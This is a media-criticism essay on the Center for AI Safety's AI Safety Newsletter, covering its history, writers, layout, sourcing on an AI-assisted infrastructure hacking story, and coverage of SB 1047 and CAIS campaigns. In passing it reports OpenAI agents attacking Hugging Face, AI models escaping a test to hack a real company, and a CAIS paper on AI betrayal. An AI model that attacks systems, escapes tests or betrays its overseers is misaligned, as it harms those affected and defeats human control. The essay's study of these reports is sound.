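# The AI Safety Newsletter of the Center for AI Safety

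## What the newsletter is and who has written it

The *AI Safety Newsletter* (AISN) is a free email newsletter on artificial intelligence and its risks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, has sent it since April 2023 through the newsletter platform Substack. It is for general readers. The line "No technical background required" appears at the top of the first issue and was still there in autumn 2026. As of early December 2026, the latest issue in the newsletter's archive is AISN #86, dated 24 November.

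Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in 2022, according to the encyclopedia article *Center for AI Safety*, and Hendrycks directs it. Its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, lists three tasks: doing safety research, building up the field of AI safety researchers, and advocating for safety standards. The research yields papers and benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. The field-building includes a computing cluster and an introductory course with the online teaching company Coursera. The advocacy includes a May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which hundreds of professors and the leaders of major AI companies signed. AISN overlaps with all three tasks. Its writers report on CAIS's papers, point readers to the course, and follow AI legislation, and a sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, lobbies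 on that legislation.

Hendrycks also has ties to the industry. *Community Perspective*, a profile from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that gave him a fellowship in 2023, lists him as an adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and to Scale AI, which supplies data for training models.

Donors pay for the newsletter. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Publications* promises readers no advertisements, no paywall, and "all the information you need and none of what you don't". There is an audio version on Spotify and Apple Podcasts. According to the *AI Safety Newsletter* sign-up page, the newsletter has more than 23,000 subscribers.

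### The first issue, and how often the others came

*AI Safety Newsletter #1* went out on 10 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. One of its three stories gathered polls and quotations about fear of AI. In a YouGov poll, 46% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. In a Monmouth University poll, 55% supported a federal agency to govern AI much as the Food and Drug Administration governs medicines. Of the AI researchers who answered a 2022 survey, 48% put the chance of extinction, or of a comparably permanent loss of human power, at 10% or higher. The story also quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind expressing similar concern, but it quoted nobody who was unworried.

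The next story was about plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and work inside programs such as Gmail. One proposal for controlling a powerful AI system had been to keep it in a "box", where it could only write text. The writers argued that plugins opened the box and that competition was contributing to this. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, its rival Anthropic gave its own model access to more than 5,000 apps. The last story summarized a paper on jobs, which estimated that 80% of American workers could use language models for at least a tenth of their tasks and expected that educated, well-paid workers would be affected most. The paper also estimated that tools such as plugins would raise the share of exposed jobs from 14% to 46%.

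A newcomer can follow nearly all of this. The writers explain "POST requests" in brackets, but they don't explain GPT-4chan, a model that a programmer trained on posts from a notorious message board.

AISN came out about once a week for its first five months. CAIS reposted most issues on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in charity and global risks. A mirror of the forum's *AI Safety Newsletter* series (2023) lists #1 on 10 April and #21 on 5 September, an average of one issue every seven and a half days. The gap between issues then grew to about two weeks. It grew further in early 2024, when #33 came out five weeks after #32.

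On the newsletter's site, the Center for AI Safety lists issues #1 to #28 for 2023. The 2024 list starts at #29, the 2025 list at #46 and the 2026 *Sitemap* at #68.

| Year | Issues | Number | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from 10 April) | #1 to #28 | 28 | 9 to 10 days |
| 2024 | #29 to #45 | 17 | about 3 weeks |
| 2025 | #46 to #67 | 22 | 16 to 17 days |
| 2026 (to 24 November) | #68 to #86 | 19 | about 17 days |

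In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety still described AISN as a "weekly newsletter" on LessWrong, another forum where issues appear. At that pace, it would have reached about #190 by then. Since 21 July 2026, it has come out every second Tuesday, for ten issues in a row.

### The first authors and the sister publications

The Effective Altruism Forum's page for the *AI Safety Newsletter* still shows the early bylines. A contributor who signs as Akash posted the first issue alone. The second and third are credited to Zhang, Hendrycks, Akash and Aidan O'Gara, so both founders of CAIS had signed the newsletter within days of its start. From the fourth issue on, the organisation's own account is listed first, which makes it harder to tell who wrote what. By April 2025 the authors included Corin Katzke, a researcher, according to a remark in AISN #51.

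That issue also announced AI Frontiers, a publication CAIS had launched the week before. CAIS now has three publications, and some of the same people work on all of them. Hendrycks is editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, and Zhang is executive editor. It publishes essays in which specialists argue for a position under their own names. In one of the first, Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that a race to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would undermine American security. In another, Jason Hausenloy argued against selling certain Nvidia chips to China. Outsiders may submit work, which AI Frontiers' *About* page says is chosen for the importance of its ideas and the accessibility of its writing. So its readers need no more technical knowledge than AISN's, but they come for opinion and debate rather than news.

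The *ML Safety Newsletter* (ML stands for machine learning) is meant for different readers. On Substack, the Center for AI Safety recommends it to readers of AISN "for highly technical safety news". It is the oldest of the three newsletters; its entry in Reletter, a commercial directory of newsletters, dates it to about 2021 and counts 18 issues in five years. Hendrycks and Alice Blair write it. Blair has also worked on AISN; the forum page *Alice Blair* lists four issues between October 2025 and April 2026, and her name is on #77 and #79.

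*Prophet Arena*, a 2025 issue of the *ML Safety Newsletter*, shows how technical the newsletter is. Each item opens with a one-sentence summary, describes the method and results, and closes with a passage headed "Why This Matters" and a link to the paper. In an item on removing dangerous material from training data, Blair and Hendrycks report that a filtered model keeps its average score on MMLU, PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag while resisting "adversarial fine-tuning attacks". They don't explain that the four names are general tests of language models, or that the attacks are attempts to retrain a model so that it reveals harmful knowledge. They do explain what a prediction market is. They expect readers to know machine learning but not necessarily betting.

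### One result in three places

In autumn 2025 all three publications featured *A Definition of AGI*, a paper by Hendrycks, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and many others that proposes a way to measure how close AI has come to artificial general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI system that matches a well-educated adult in the range and skill of its thinking. It divides cognition into ten areas, taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, and scores a model from 0 to 100%, with each area worth up to 10%.

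*AI Safety Newsletter #64*, of 16 October 2025, covers the paper in six short paragraphs. It first explains why the paper was written: people keep changing what counts as AGI, so nobody can say how far off it is. It then covers the definition, the theory behind it and the uneven profile of current models. The writers single out long-term memory, where models score near zero, and describe this weakness as a kind of "amnesia" that forces a system to relearn its context in every conversation. The newsletter ends its coverage with the scores, 27% for GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-5.

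The *ML Safety Newsletter* covered the paper five weeks later, in its seventeenth issue, and began with the results. Its opening summary reports that leading AI systems score 57% on tests of general intelligence and can do 2.5% of remote freelance work. The second figure comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark by CAIS and Scale AI in which human judges decide whether a client would accept an AI agent's work on real freelance projects. AISN had covered the index in a separate story in #65. Specialists can follow two benchmarks in one sentence, but a lay reader would probably wonder what 57% of general intelligence could mean, which AISN explains more gradually.

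The one-point difference between the two newsletters probably comes from the paper. Its website now also gives 57%, and its authors may have revised the score after AISN #64 went out. The 2.5% figure is out of date. CAIS reports in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that the newest models complete substantially more of the freelance projects.

The AI Frontiers essay "AGI's Last Bottlenecks" makes a forecast based on what is evidently the same work. According to its standfirst, AI is already halfway to AGI, and what remains is mostly "business-as-usual research and engineering". Neither the paper's scores nor AISN's account of them supports that forecast, since a score of 57% doesn't show how hard the other 43 points will be.

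### A professional writer

AISN #64 also carried a notice that said "we're hiring a writer for the newsletter." The issue's own flaws are a fair reason to hire one. Two of its sentences on the AGI paper follow the paper's abstract almost word for word, including the phrase "critical deficits in foundational cognitive machinery", which is unsuitable for readers without a technical background. The issue also describes GPT-5 as an "anticipated" model, although OpenAI had released it that August.

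Laura Hiscott is now the newsletter's lead writer. Its feed credits her with AISN #74, of 3 June 2026, and lists her first on every issue since, with Hendrycks as co-author. Her AI Frontiers profile describes her as a staff writer with more than six years in science communication, in press offices and at magazines. She studied physics at Imperial College London and trained at the European Southern Observatory, an astronomical research organisation. The essays on her profile page include "AGI's Last Bottlenecks".

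The *AI Safety Newsletter* of 3 June reads differently from earlier issues in at least two ways, though much is the same. The greeting has not changed since 2023, and the habit of opening paragraphs with a bold sentence that states the point dates from the first issue.

Hiscott's issue #74 explains hard material more patiently than *AI Safety Newsletter #23* did in 2023. The earlier issue covered representation engineering, a technique from CAIS and its collaborators for reading and steering a model's internal workings. It compared the reading part to "taking a snapshot of what the AI is thinking", and reported record results on a truthfulness benchmark without naming the benchmark or giving a figure. The comparison is easy to follow, but a reader would not learn what the researchers had measured. Hiscott had a harder subject, an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician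 Paul Erdős. She describes the problem in terms anyone can picture, as placing points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős had proposed an upper limit on the number of such pairs in 1946. She then quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers on why this result matters more than the obscure problems AI had solved earlier in the year.

The other difference is that earlier writers gave their own opinions. In #51, they disagreed with parts of *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario of AI development, and in #64 they advised the United States to build up its own production of rare earth metals. In her story on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) about AI, Hiscott reports other people's criticisms instead. One critic thinks that the Pope dodged the hard questions about machines that surpass human intelligence, another dislikes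 his apparent dismissal of AI personhood, and a third complaint is about the Vatican's invitation to a co-founder of Anthropic. This is ordinary news reporting, but her story on a CAIS paper in the same issue includes no outside critic.

Two issues from different years are weak evidence of a change in style, and the subjects have changed too. Three of the first seven issues of 2025 took their titles from papers or benchmarks, such as "Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval". None of the twelve lead headlines from #75 to #86 is about a research paper. They cover model releases, cyberattacks, the White House accord with six AI companies, and the midterm elections. Some of this shift must reflect the news, since governments and courts had far more to do with AI in 2026. The headlines had also started to change before Hiscott's first known byline. Six issues earlier, #68 was titled "Moltbook Exposes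 Risky AI Behavior", which could run in any newspaper.

The newsletter still contains small mistakes. The introduction to #74 lists a story on the Musk v. Altman trial and another on AI safety in mainstream politics. Neither is among the main stories, and both subjects are in the title of #73, so somebody seems to have copied the introduction from the previous issue. The mistake was still in the newsletter's feed eleven days later.

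## How an issue is chosen, written and laid out

The fullest public account of how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) makes the newsletter is its job advertisement, *Newsletter Editor*, which has circulated since September 2025. CAIS wants one person to run the whole process each week. The editor follows AI safety news daily and picks "the few stories that matter most". Early in the week, the editor takes that choice to colleagues, including the executive director, for "high-level approval". The editor then writes the stories, puts them through a round of revisions, publishes the issue and works with the team to distribute it.

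Colleagues therefore see an issue twice, first as a list of topics and then as a draft. As CAIS's director, Hendrycks has a say in the process, and he is listed as a co-author of recent issues. CAIS may have changed the routine since it wrote the advertisement. The newsletter now comes out every two weeks, which leaves more time for each step. The lead story in AISN #80 relies on an Axios report of 25 August 2026, and the issue went out a week later, on 1 September.

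CAIS asks candidates for "a solid understanding of AI risks" and wants them to be motivated by its mission of reducing those risks. They must also be organised and write clear, accurate and enjoyable prose. CAIS doesn't ask for experience in journalism, and the job site Built In lists the post as entry level, at $80,000 to $110,000 a year. In an earlier advertisement, *Contributing Writer*, CAIS looked for journalists with "rigorous fact-checking standards" who would welcome a structured editorial process. The later advertisement doesn't mention fact-checking, so any checking by a second person presumably happens in the single round of revisions. An editor who shares the mission will probably know the field well but may be slower to doubt an alarming story.

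CAIS was still looking for an editor in 2026. In AISN #70, *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*, it invited applicants to help "surface the most compelling stories in AI safety". The invitation gives no further criteria for choosing stories, but successive issues offer some clues.

A story on the closing list can become a main story in a later issue. AISN #73, *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*, gave one sentence to an OpenAI model's disproof of a mathematical conjecture, which was a main story in the next issue. Coverage can also shrink. The dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic was in the title of #69, but when a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, #80 covered the ruling in one sentence and left out the judge's reasons. Three consecutive issues covered an attack by OpenAI's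 agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as new information came out.

### The layout

Every 2026 issue opens with the same greeting, a one- or two-sentence preview and a line about the audio version. Two or three main stories follow. Each has a headline and usually a short introduction, and most of the paragraphs after it begin with a sentence in bold. "In Other News" then lists items under the headings Government, Industry and Civil Society, and the issue ends with links to CAIS's other work.

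AISN #80 has two main stories and 21 short items, eight of them under Government, six under Industry and seven under Civil Society. Nearly all the short items are one sentence long. "Civil Society" seems to be for whatever doesn't fit elsewhere. In #80 it includes an essay by Bill Gates and a poll of young Americans, but also a sprinting robot from the Chinese company Unitree and a report on gangs that target trucks carrying data center equipment.

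The writers are mostly careful in these items to show whose claim they are passing on. They write that a robotics company "claims" its model learns by watching people, and they put OpenAI's praise for its own chip in quotation marks. But one sentence leaves no room to explain why an item matters. In #80 they report that OpenAI had released details of its safety work "while one of its training runs is on hold". They don't say which run it was or why OpenAI had stopped it, though that may well be the more important news.

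### Reading only the bold sentences

The bold sentences help readers in a hurry. The lead story of #80 has five, totaling 56 words, less than a tenth of the text. Read in order, they make a complete argument. Iranian hackers are suspected of using AI against infrastructure in the United States and Britain. Experts have warned that American water systems are vulnerable to such attacks. Chinese hackers using AI have more than doubled their attack volume. AI currently helps attackers more than defenders, and attacks may become more numerous and more sophisticated.

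The bold text mainly leaves out evidence. Someone who read only the bold text wouldn't learn who had counted the Chinese attacks, why water systems attract hackers, or that defenders can use AI too. They would also miss Project Watershed 250, a federal pilot program to find and fix weaknesses at facilities in Texas. The most alarming passage, a comparison with nuclear weapons, is also in ordinary type. It comes at the end of the paragraph that contains the last bold sentence, a mild forecast.

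The method works less well for research papers. In #74, the Center for AI Safety opens one paragraph on its own paper about disloyal AI systems with the bold label "Three types of AI betrayal," from which a hurried reader learns only that there are three types.

### Hackers and water systems

The lead story in #80 mixes news reports, an explanation and a forecast, and the writers don't always mark where one ends and the next begins.

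They start with a warning of 19 August, which they attribute to CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CISA issued it jointly with the NSA, FBI, DOE and EPA as *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). PLCs, or programmable logic controllers, are small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. The agencies warned that hackers were searching the internet for poorly protected Siemens controllers and using AI to write scripts that could break into them. The hackers disguised these scripts as ordinary monitoring tools.

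AISN reports that hackers "are using AI-generated code to attack critical infrastructure". This is a fair summary, since the agencies call the threat active and describe hackers reading and changing data on the controllers. But it omits the agencies' judgment that the hackers were probably exploring their targets and testing techniques in order to cause disruption later. AISN also replaces "Siemens controllers" with "computing components", which is easier for a general reader but doesn't tell water plant operators which equipment is affected.

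AISN notes that the agencies named no culprit. To connect the warning with Iran, it cites a break-in at a British power plant and Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026). According to AISN, "experts" told Axios that the same Iran-backed group was "reasonably likely" to be behind the attacks on both countries. Axios attributes that view to one person, Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks, who had "medium confidence" in it. AISN changed one expert into several, and "reasonably likely" sounds a little more certain than "medium confidence".

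The first bold sentence depends on this link. The agencies reported that hackers, whom they didn't name, had used AI in attacks on American equipment. The accusation against Iran came from press reports about the British plant, and nothing in Axios's account of that break-in shows that the hackers used AI there. Mueller told Axios that it wasn't publicly known what type of plant the hackers had attacked or which devices they had reached. The claim that Iranian hackers were using AI against both countries therefore combines two separate findings, which one expert linked with moderate confidence.

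"Suspected" is a fair word for a claim like that, but it doesn't appear in the headline or the preview, and the wording gets more cautious as the story goes on.

| Place in AISN #80 | Wording | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | AI "is enabling" Iranian and Chinese hackers to launch far more attacks | None |
| Headline | "Hackers Are Using AI to Scale Up Attacks on Critical Infrastructure" | None, though it names no country |
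| Introduction | "Recent reports suggest" that Iranian and Chinese groups are doing this | "suggest" |
| First bold sentence | Iranian hackers "are suspected of using AI" | "suspected" |
| Rest of that paragraph | The same group is "reasonably likely" to be responsible | "reasonably likely" |

Readers who stop at the preview therefore miss the hedge in the bold sentences. In one lapse further down, AISN's writers state that "news emerged" of Iranian hackers breaking into the British plant, as if this were settled. But Axios credits the story to the Telegraph, and CBS News' *Iran-linked hackers blamed for taking down U.K. power plant for first time* (2026) has "reports say" in its headline.

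The writers could have made a stronger case that Iran was behind the American attacks. Hackers had disrupted water systems in more than 30 Minnesota communities in late July. The federal government had not officially confirmed who was responsible as of 4 August, according to the University of Minnesota's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). But by the time of the agencies' warning two weeks later, CyberScoop was reporting that the government blamed Iran for the recent campaign against water systems, a report AISN leaves out.

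The Chinese part of the story comes from a Bloomberg report, which NDTV seems to have carried as *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, claimed that attacks had more than doubled. The article gives no number of attacks and no dates for the comparison, so readers can't tell how large the increase was. AISN states the claim in bold without qualification, then credits Bloomberg and unnamed "Taiwanese researchers" in the text. It leaves out the researchers' remark that they couldn't always identify which AI model the hackers had used.

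The headline also fits this part badly. In NDTV's version, the recent targets are Taiwanese companies and a Western think tank, which would not normally count as critical infrastructure. Yet in AISN's introduction, the writers group Iranian and Chinese hackers together and say "their targets" include critical infrastructure in the United States and Britain. They then bring up intrusions at the Justice Department, NASA and other federal bodies, but honestly concede that there was "no mention of whether AI was involved", which leaves no reason to include the intrusions in this story.

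### Why a small water plant is worth attacking

The best part of the story is its explanation of why hackers would bother with small water plants, which draws on the Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Sewer Systems Are Surprisingly Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks* (2026). The United States has about 170,000 drinking-water and wastewater systems, and no control room connects them. Attackers used to have to break into them one at a time, which was seldom worth the work because each break-in would inconvenience perhaps a few thousand people. AI can do much of the repetitive searching and probing at many plants at once, so small targets become worthwhile. AISN explains this in a few plain sentences that require no knowledge of computing.

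It uses only half of the argument, however. The Foundation for American Innovation also points out that these scattered plants buy their equipment from the same few manufacturers. Of 713 government security advisories affecting the water sector since 2010, more than half concerned products from four companies. A method that works at one plant may therefore work at hundreds of others. Without this half, a reader might wonder why an AI system wouldn't have to start afresh at each plant.

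The foundation's main example also complicates AISN's story. In 2023 a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard searched the internet for one model of controller and logged in with the factory password, 1111. It found at least 11 American targets, including a brewery and an aquatics center, and the foundation doesn't suggest that the group needed AI. Experts similarly told Axios that AI is reducing the time and skill hackers need but not fundamentally changing how they get in. AISN mentions the lower skills barrier but not how low it already was.

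The order of the paragraph could also mislead readers. AISN describes the July attacks on more than 100 water facilities, then writes that the foundation's analysis "explains" why such systems appeal to hackers. But the foundation published its analysis on 14 July, before the Minnesota attacks, so it is a good prediction of them rather than an investigation.

### The forecast

The last two paragraphs of the story are mostly the newsletter's own judgment. The writers argue, quoting the political newspaper The Hill in support, that attackers currently have the advantage because they can scan thousands of systems for one weakness, while defenders must repair each device separately. The foundation's account of repairs also supports their argument. A water utility must test each software fix against its own equipment and find a safe time to install it, and many small utilities have no cybersecurity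 staff.

The writers then say that when AI systems can attack infrastructure from start to finish without help, they "could effectively be a new superweapon" and do harm comparable with nuclear weapons. They add that such systems might be easier to acquire than nuclear weapons, and so upset the balance of power. They cite no source for these claims. They hedge with "could", but they write "when" rather than "if", and nothing in the layout separates the prediction from the reporting above it.

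The agencies' warning gives the forecast some support. They expect AI to reduce "dramatically" the expertise that an attack requires, and they list safety accidents and failures that spread between connected systems among the possible results, but nothing they describe comes close to a nuclear weapon. The larger problem is that AISN goes from a four-day shutdown to a comparison with nuclear war without saying how little damage the attacks had done so far. According to Axios, hackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. The British shutdown did not affect the country's wider power supply.

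The other main story in #80, on the Hugging Face attack, does include a skeptic. After reporting that some agents appeared to "self-sacrifice" for the group, the newsletter quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objects that software can't sacrifice itself because it isn't alive. The infrastructure story includes no skeptic, although Axios had a passage on the limited damage that the newsletter could have used.

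### The Pope's encyclical

*The Pope’s Encyclical & AI Betrayal Could Deter Reckless AI Use* (AISN #74) leads with a four-paragraph story on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. The first bold sentence mentions unemployment and AI relationships. The second states that the encyclical "did not explicitly mention extinction risks". The other two cover criticism of the Church's contacts with technology companies and suggestions that AI helped the Pope write the text.

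A reader who skims the issue would learn more about reactions to the encyclical than about what the Pope wrote in it. The first paragraph includes his warning about the concentration of power and his call for wide public discussion of AI's values, but neither is in bold.

The point about extinction is accurate, and the writers credit it to others. It evidently comes from a commentary that also appeared on LessWrong as *Pope Leo’s first AI encyclical*. The writers usefully add that a Church document from January 2025, before Leo became pope, did discuss superintelligence and the threat to human existence. Readers of a newsletter on AI safety would probably want to know that the subject had disappeared, but the paragraph about this omission leaves less space for what the Pope did include.

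AISN mentions autonomous weapons and lost jobs as concerns but, surprisingly, omits the Pope's call for governments to regulate AI companies. A summary in the forum post *New Vatican encyclical on AI governance* lists that call alongside calls for retraining workers whose jobs are at risk and for human responsibility in every decision about using weapons. Wagman (2026), in *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone*, also gives regulation a central place, describing the encyclical as a call for AI to be "disarmed and regulated". CAIS campaigns for safety standards, so the call for regulation was a convenient point for it to report, and the omission looks more like a result of the four-paragraph format than of advocacy.

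The writers handle the claim about AI authorship more carefully than the claim about Iran. They use the word "suggestions" in the bold sentence, and qualify the claim in the text with "may have been used" and "if true". But they credit the evidence only to "an effective altruist". They don't explain this term for a member of a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, and a general reader may well not know it.

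### Mistakes and corrections

The preview of #74 mistakenly lists the topics of #73 and doesn't mention the encyclical, though the subtitle and headlines are correct. The topics are in a different order than in the published preview of #73, which suggests that somebody used an early draft of that issue as a template and forgot to replace the sentence.

CAIS has no visible system for corrections. Neither #73 nor #80 includes a correction notice, and the newsletter site's menu lists a home page, an archive and an "About" page, but no page for errors. Neither of the two job advertisements mentions corrections. Readers can leave comments, though a long one under #80 is about a theory of machine consciousness, not the hacking story.

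The newsletter returns to stories when better information appears. It reported on the Hugging Face attack in #78 and #79, then returned to it in #80 with OpenAI's full technical report and an independent investigation. This works for stories that stay in the news, but it is less likely to fix a small error such as the extra experts in the Axios story, because no later event will give the writers a reason to reread that sentence.

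## How it reports on matters in which CAIS has a stake

CAIS does research, campaigns for laws and publishes news about both. In *AISN #28* (2023), a review of its year, CAIS stated that reducing the risks of AI "requires research and regulation". It listed its newsletters under "Advocacy" and described them as a source of accurate and credible information for the public. In the next review, *AISN #45* (2024), it moved AISN to "Field-Building", so neither review classed the newsletter as journalism.

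The newsletter has no advertisers, but it has a conflict of interest because CAIS wants certain laws to pass and certain ideas to spread, and its director has a say in which stories run. On the whole, the writers are better at telling readers about CAIS's stake than at reporting the other side, except when the subject is xAI.

### A bill that CAIS's sister organisation sponsored

On 7 February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. The CAIS Action Fund co-sponsored it. In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill by proposing it or helping to write it, and then lobbying for it.

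Two weeks later, AISN #31 explained the bill at length. It would apply to models that might be more capable than any already shown to be safe. Their developers would have to protect them from theft and be able to shut them down completely. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", a term that covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and certain kinds of damage above $500 million. Companies would certify their own compliance, and a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would collect the information. If a company broke the law, the attorney general could sue, and a judge could fine it up to 30% of what the model had cost to develop. In an emergency, the company might have to destroy the model. Cloud providers would have to check the identity of customers who wanted large amounts of computing power.

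The account is clear and links to the bill's text, but the writers quoted no opponent. They named two limitations, both reasons to want a stronger law: companies would certify themselves, and the law would reach only developers in California. The second conflicts with *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, which stated that the bill would apply to every company doing business in the state.

CAIS disclosed its role in #31, #40 and *AI Safety Newsletter #42*, which covered the end of the bill. It added a similar note to *AI Safety Newsletter #35*, which had a story on AI lobbying in general.

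| Issue (2024) | Subject | Disclosure | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| #31, February | The new bill | The Action Fund "co-sponsored" it | In brackets, at the end of the first paragraph |
| #35, May | Lobbying on AI | The Action Fund "also engages in lobbying" | Under the label "Disclosure", at the end of the story |
| #40, August | The debate over the bill | The bill "is cosponsored by CAIS Action Fund" | Mid-sentence, in the third paragraph |
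| #42, October | The veto | The Action Fund "was a co-sponsor" | In brackets, at the end of the first paragraph |

The notes are accurate but easy to miss. A reader commented under #40 that people at CAIS seemed to have been involved in the bill and that "maybe that should be clarified". The reader admitted to skimming, and CAIS had disclosed its involvement in the middle of a sentence about the bill's aims. The label in #35 is much harder to overlook, though CAIS used the same brackets to invite donations.

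The story in #35 is also more balanced than the ones on SB 1047. Most of it describes how companies such as IBM, Meta and Nvidia were fighting safety rules. But it ends with Ted Lieu, a congressman who had signed CAIS's statement on extinction risk and still wanted to know "what is the threat or the harm" before he would legislate. The writers also repeat a report in Time that OpenAI and Anthropic asked for weak rules in private. One commenter on the copy that CAIS posted on LessWrong thought that the writers had quoted Time fairly but that Time's article was probably misleading about Anthropic.

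### The case against SB 1047

By August 2024 the bill's best-known critic was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In #40, the Center for AI Safety gives one sentence to the firm's argument that the bill would stifle innovation, close small businesses and "let China take the lead on AI development". The bill by then covered only models that cost more than $100 million to develop, so a reader may wonder how it could close a small business. The newsletter doesn't explain this, which makes the objection look weaker than it is. Small firms often build on models that large developers give away, and a developer facing lawsuits might stop giving them away.

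The newsletter gives Wiener's reply two paragraphs and adds that he "rightly observes" that many critics misunderstand the bill. It supports this with a good example, that the shutdown rule covered only models still under the developer's control and so would not have outlawed open-source models. It also mentions that academics who claimed otherwise had received money from Andreessen Horowitz, but it doesn't look into the funding of the bill's supporters. It reports that 82% of California voters backed the bill's core provisions, but doesn't name the pollster.

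The most specific objections in #40 come from Anthropic, which was willing to support the bill if Wiener changed it. Anthropic wanted to remove the Frontier Model Division, the identity checks on cloud customers and the references to perjury. It also wanted to limit penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk. The writers then report that a committee had passed the bill with "significant amendments", but they don't list them. Bustamante (2024) lists them in a short legal report, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*. Wiener had removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury, so Anthropic got at least two of the things it asked for. Leaving this out didn't help CAIS, since the changes were evidence that the bill's author listened to industry.

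The State Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. AISN #42 treats him fairly. Without rebutting them, it quotes his main reason, that the bill took no account of whether an AI system was used in risky settings, and his fear that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

They are less generous to the other opponents. Marc Andreessen "celebrated the veto", as did the investors Reid Hoffman and Ron Conway, whom the writers describe as major Newsom donors with financial interests in AI companies. They do not give any of the three men's arguments. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quoted Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, who thanked Newsom for standing up for "small entrepreneurs and academia" against big technology companies. Friedland (2024), in a newsletter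 from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported OpenAI's view that AI regulation was best left to the federal government. Friedland also noted that Newsom had signed several narrower AI laws, including one requiring watermarks on AI-generated content. Someone who read only AISN could have concluded that only the governor and rich investors disliked the bill.

Reporting political donations is legitimate, but supporters also pressured Newsom, with more than 4,000 calls to his office in September alone. The Center for AI Safety mentions those calls in its review of 2024 but not in #42. In the same review, it counts "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition behind the bill, although answering a poll question doesn't make someone a member of a coalition.

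Still, the newsletter uses calmer language than the campaign material. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint press release, the CAIS Action Fund and two allied groups called the veto a setback for responsible AI development "around the world". The strongest language in #42 is a quotation from Wiener. A year later, *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53, California's next attempt, the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. That description is defensible, and it is also the one a sponsor of SB 1047 would choose.

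### Endorsing a policy and promoting a campaign

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In the middle of its story on the commitments, *AI Safety Newsletter #16* states that CAIS "supports these commitments" as a precedent for binding law. A newspaper would keep such a sentence for its editorial page, but it is useful in a newsletter with the publisher's name at the top, because readers know where CAIS stands and can allow for it. The sentence before it is more of a problem, because it calls the commitments "timely and technically well-informed" as if this were another fact about them.

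The writers found fault despite CAIS's support. They pointed out that the companies had not agreed to disclose their training data or to hold back a model that proved dangerous, and that they could still release their models for anyone to use. As with SB 1047, the complaint is always that the measure does too little. People who wanted no regulation at all get one line in the closing links, where the writers describe them as "prominent technologists" with "a Darwinian ideology" without giving their names or reasons.

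AISN #83, of 13 October 2026, leads with a later set of promises, the White House Accord, which six AI companies had signed. On the newsletter's front page, CAIS advertises a second topic, "the Team Human campaign", but doesn't mention its own part in it there.

The campaign's website, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, presents it as the work of online creators, including the YouTuber Mark Rober and the animation channel Kurzgesagt, who have more than 300 million subscribers between them. Visitors sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and CAIS promises to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The form asks for a postal code so that the campaign can also send each signature to the signer's own representative. Signers can't tell from the form whether CAIS also founded the campaign or pays for it.

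The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported in April that some people in AI safety were sponsoring social media posts and working with influencers such as Hank Green. This doesn't show that anyone paid Team Human's creators. Some of them give reasons that have little to do with losing control of AI, such as protecting the environment or fighting misinformation.

CAIS only had an opinion about the 2023 commitments, but it participates in Team Human. The campaign also uses events that AISN covers as news. The creator of the channel Joseph's Machines signed because AI models had escaped a test and hacked a real company, evidently a reference to the Hugging Face attack. A story on Team Human therefore needs a disclosure at least as plain as the one in #35.

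### CAIS's own papers as news

In May 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* had three main stories. Two were about current events: the talks between the United States and China, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The third was about a CAIS paper on "Eigenism", an ethical theory meant for both humans and AI systems.

According to the paper, a person or an AI is a pattern of information, and self-interest is the wish to preserve that pattern wherever it exists. On this view, an AI system that made a thousand identical copies of itself and then shut down 999 would lose nothing that mattered. But an AI that had built up a long shared history with someone would lose part of itself if that person died, so it would have a self-interested reason to protect them.

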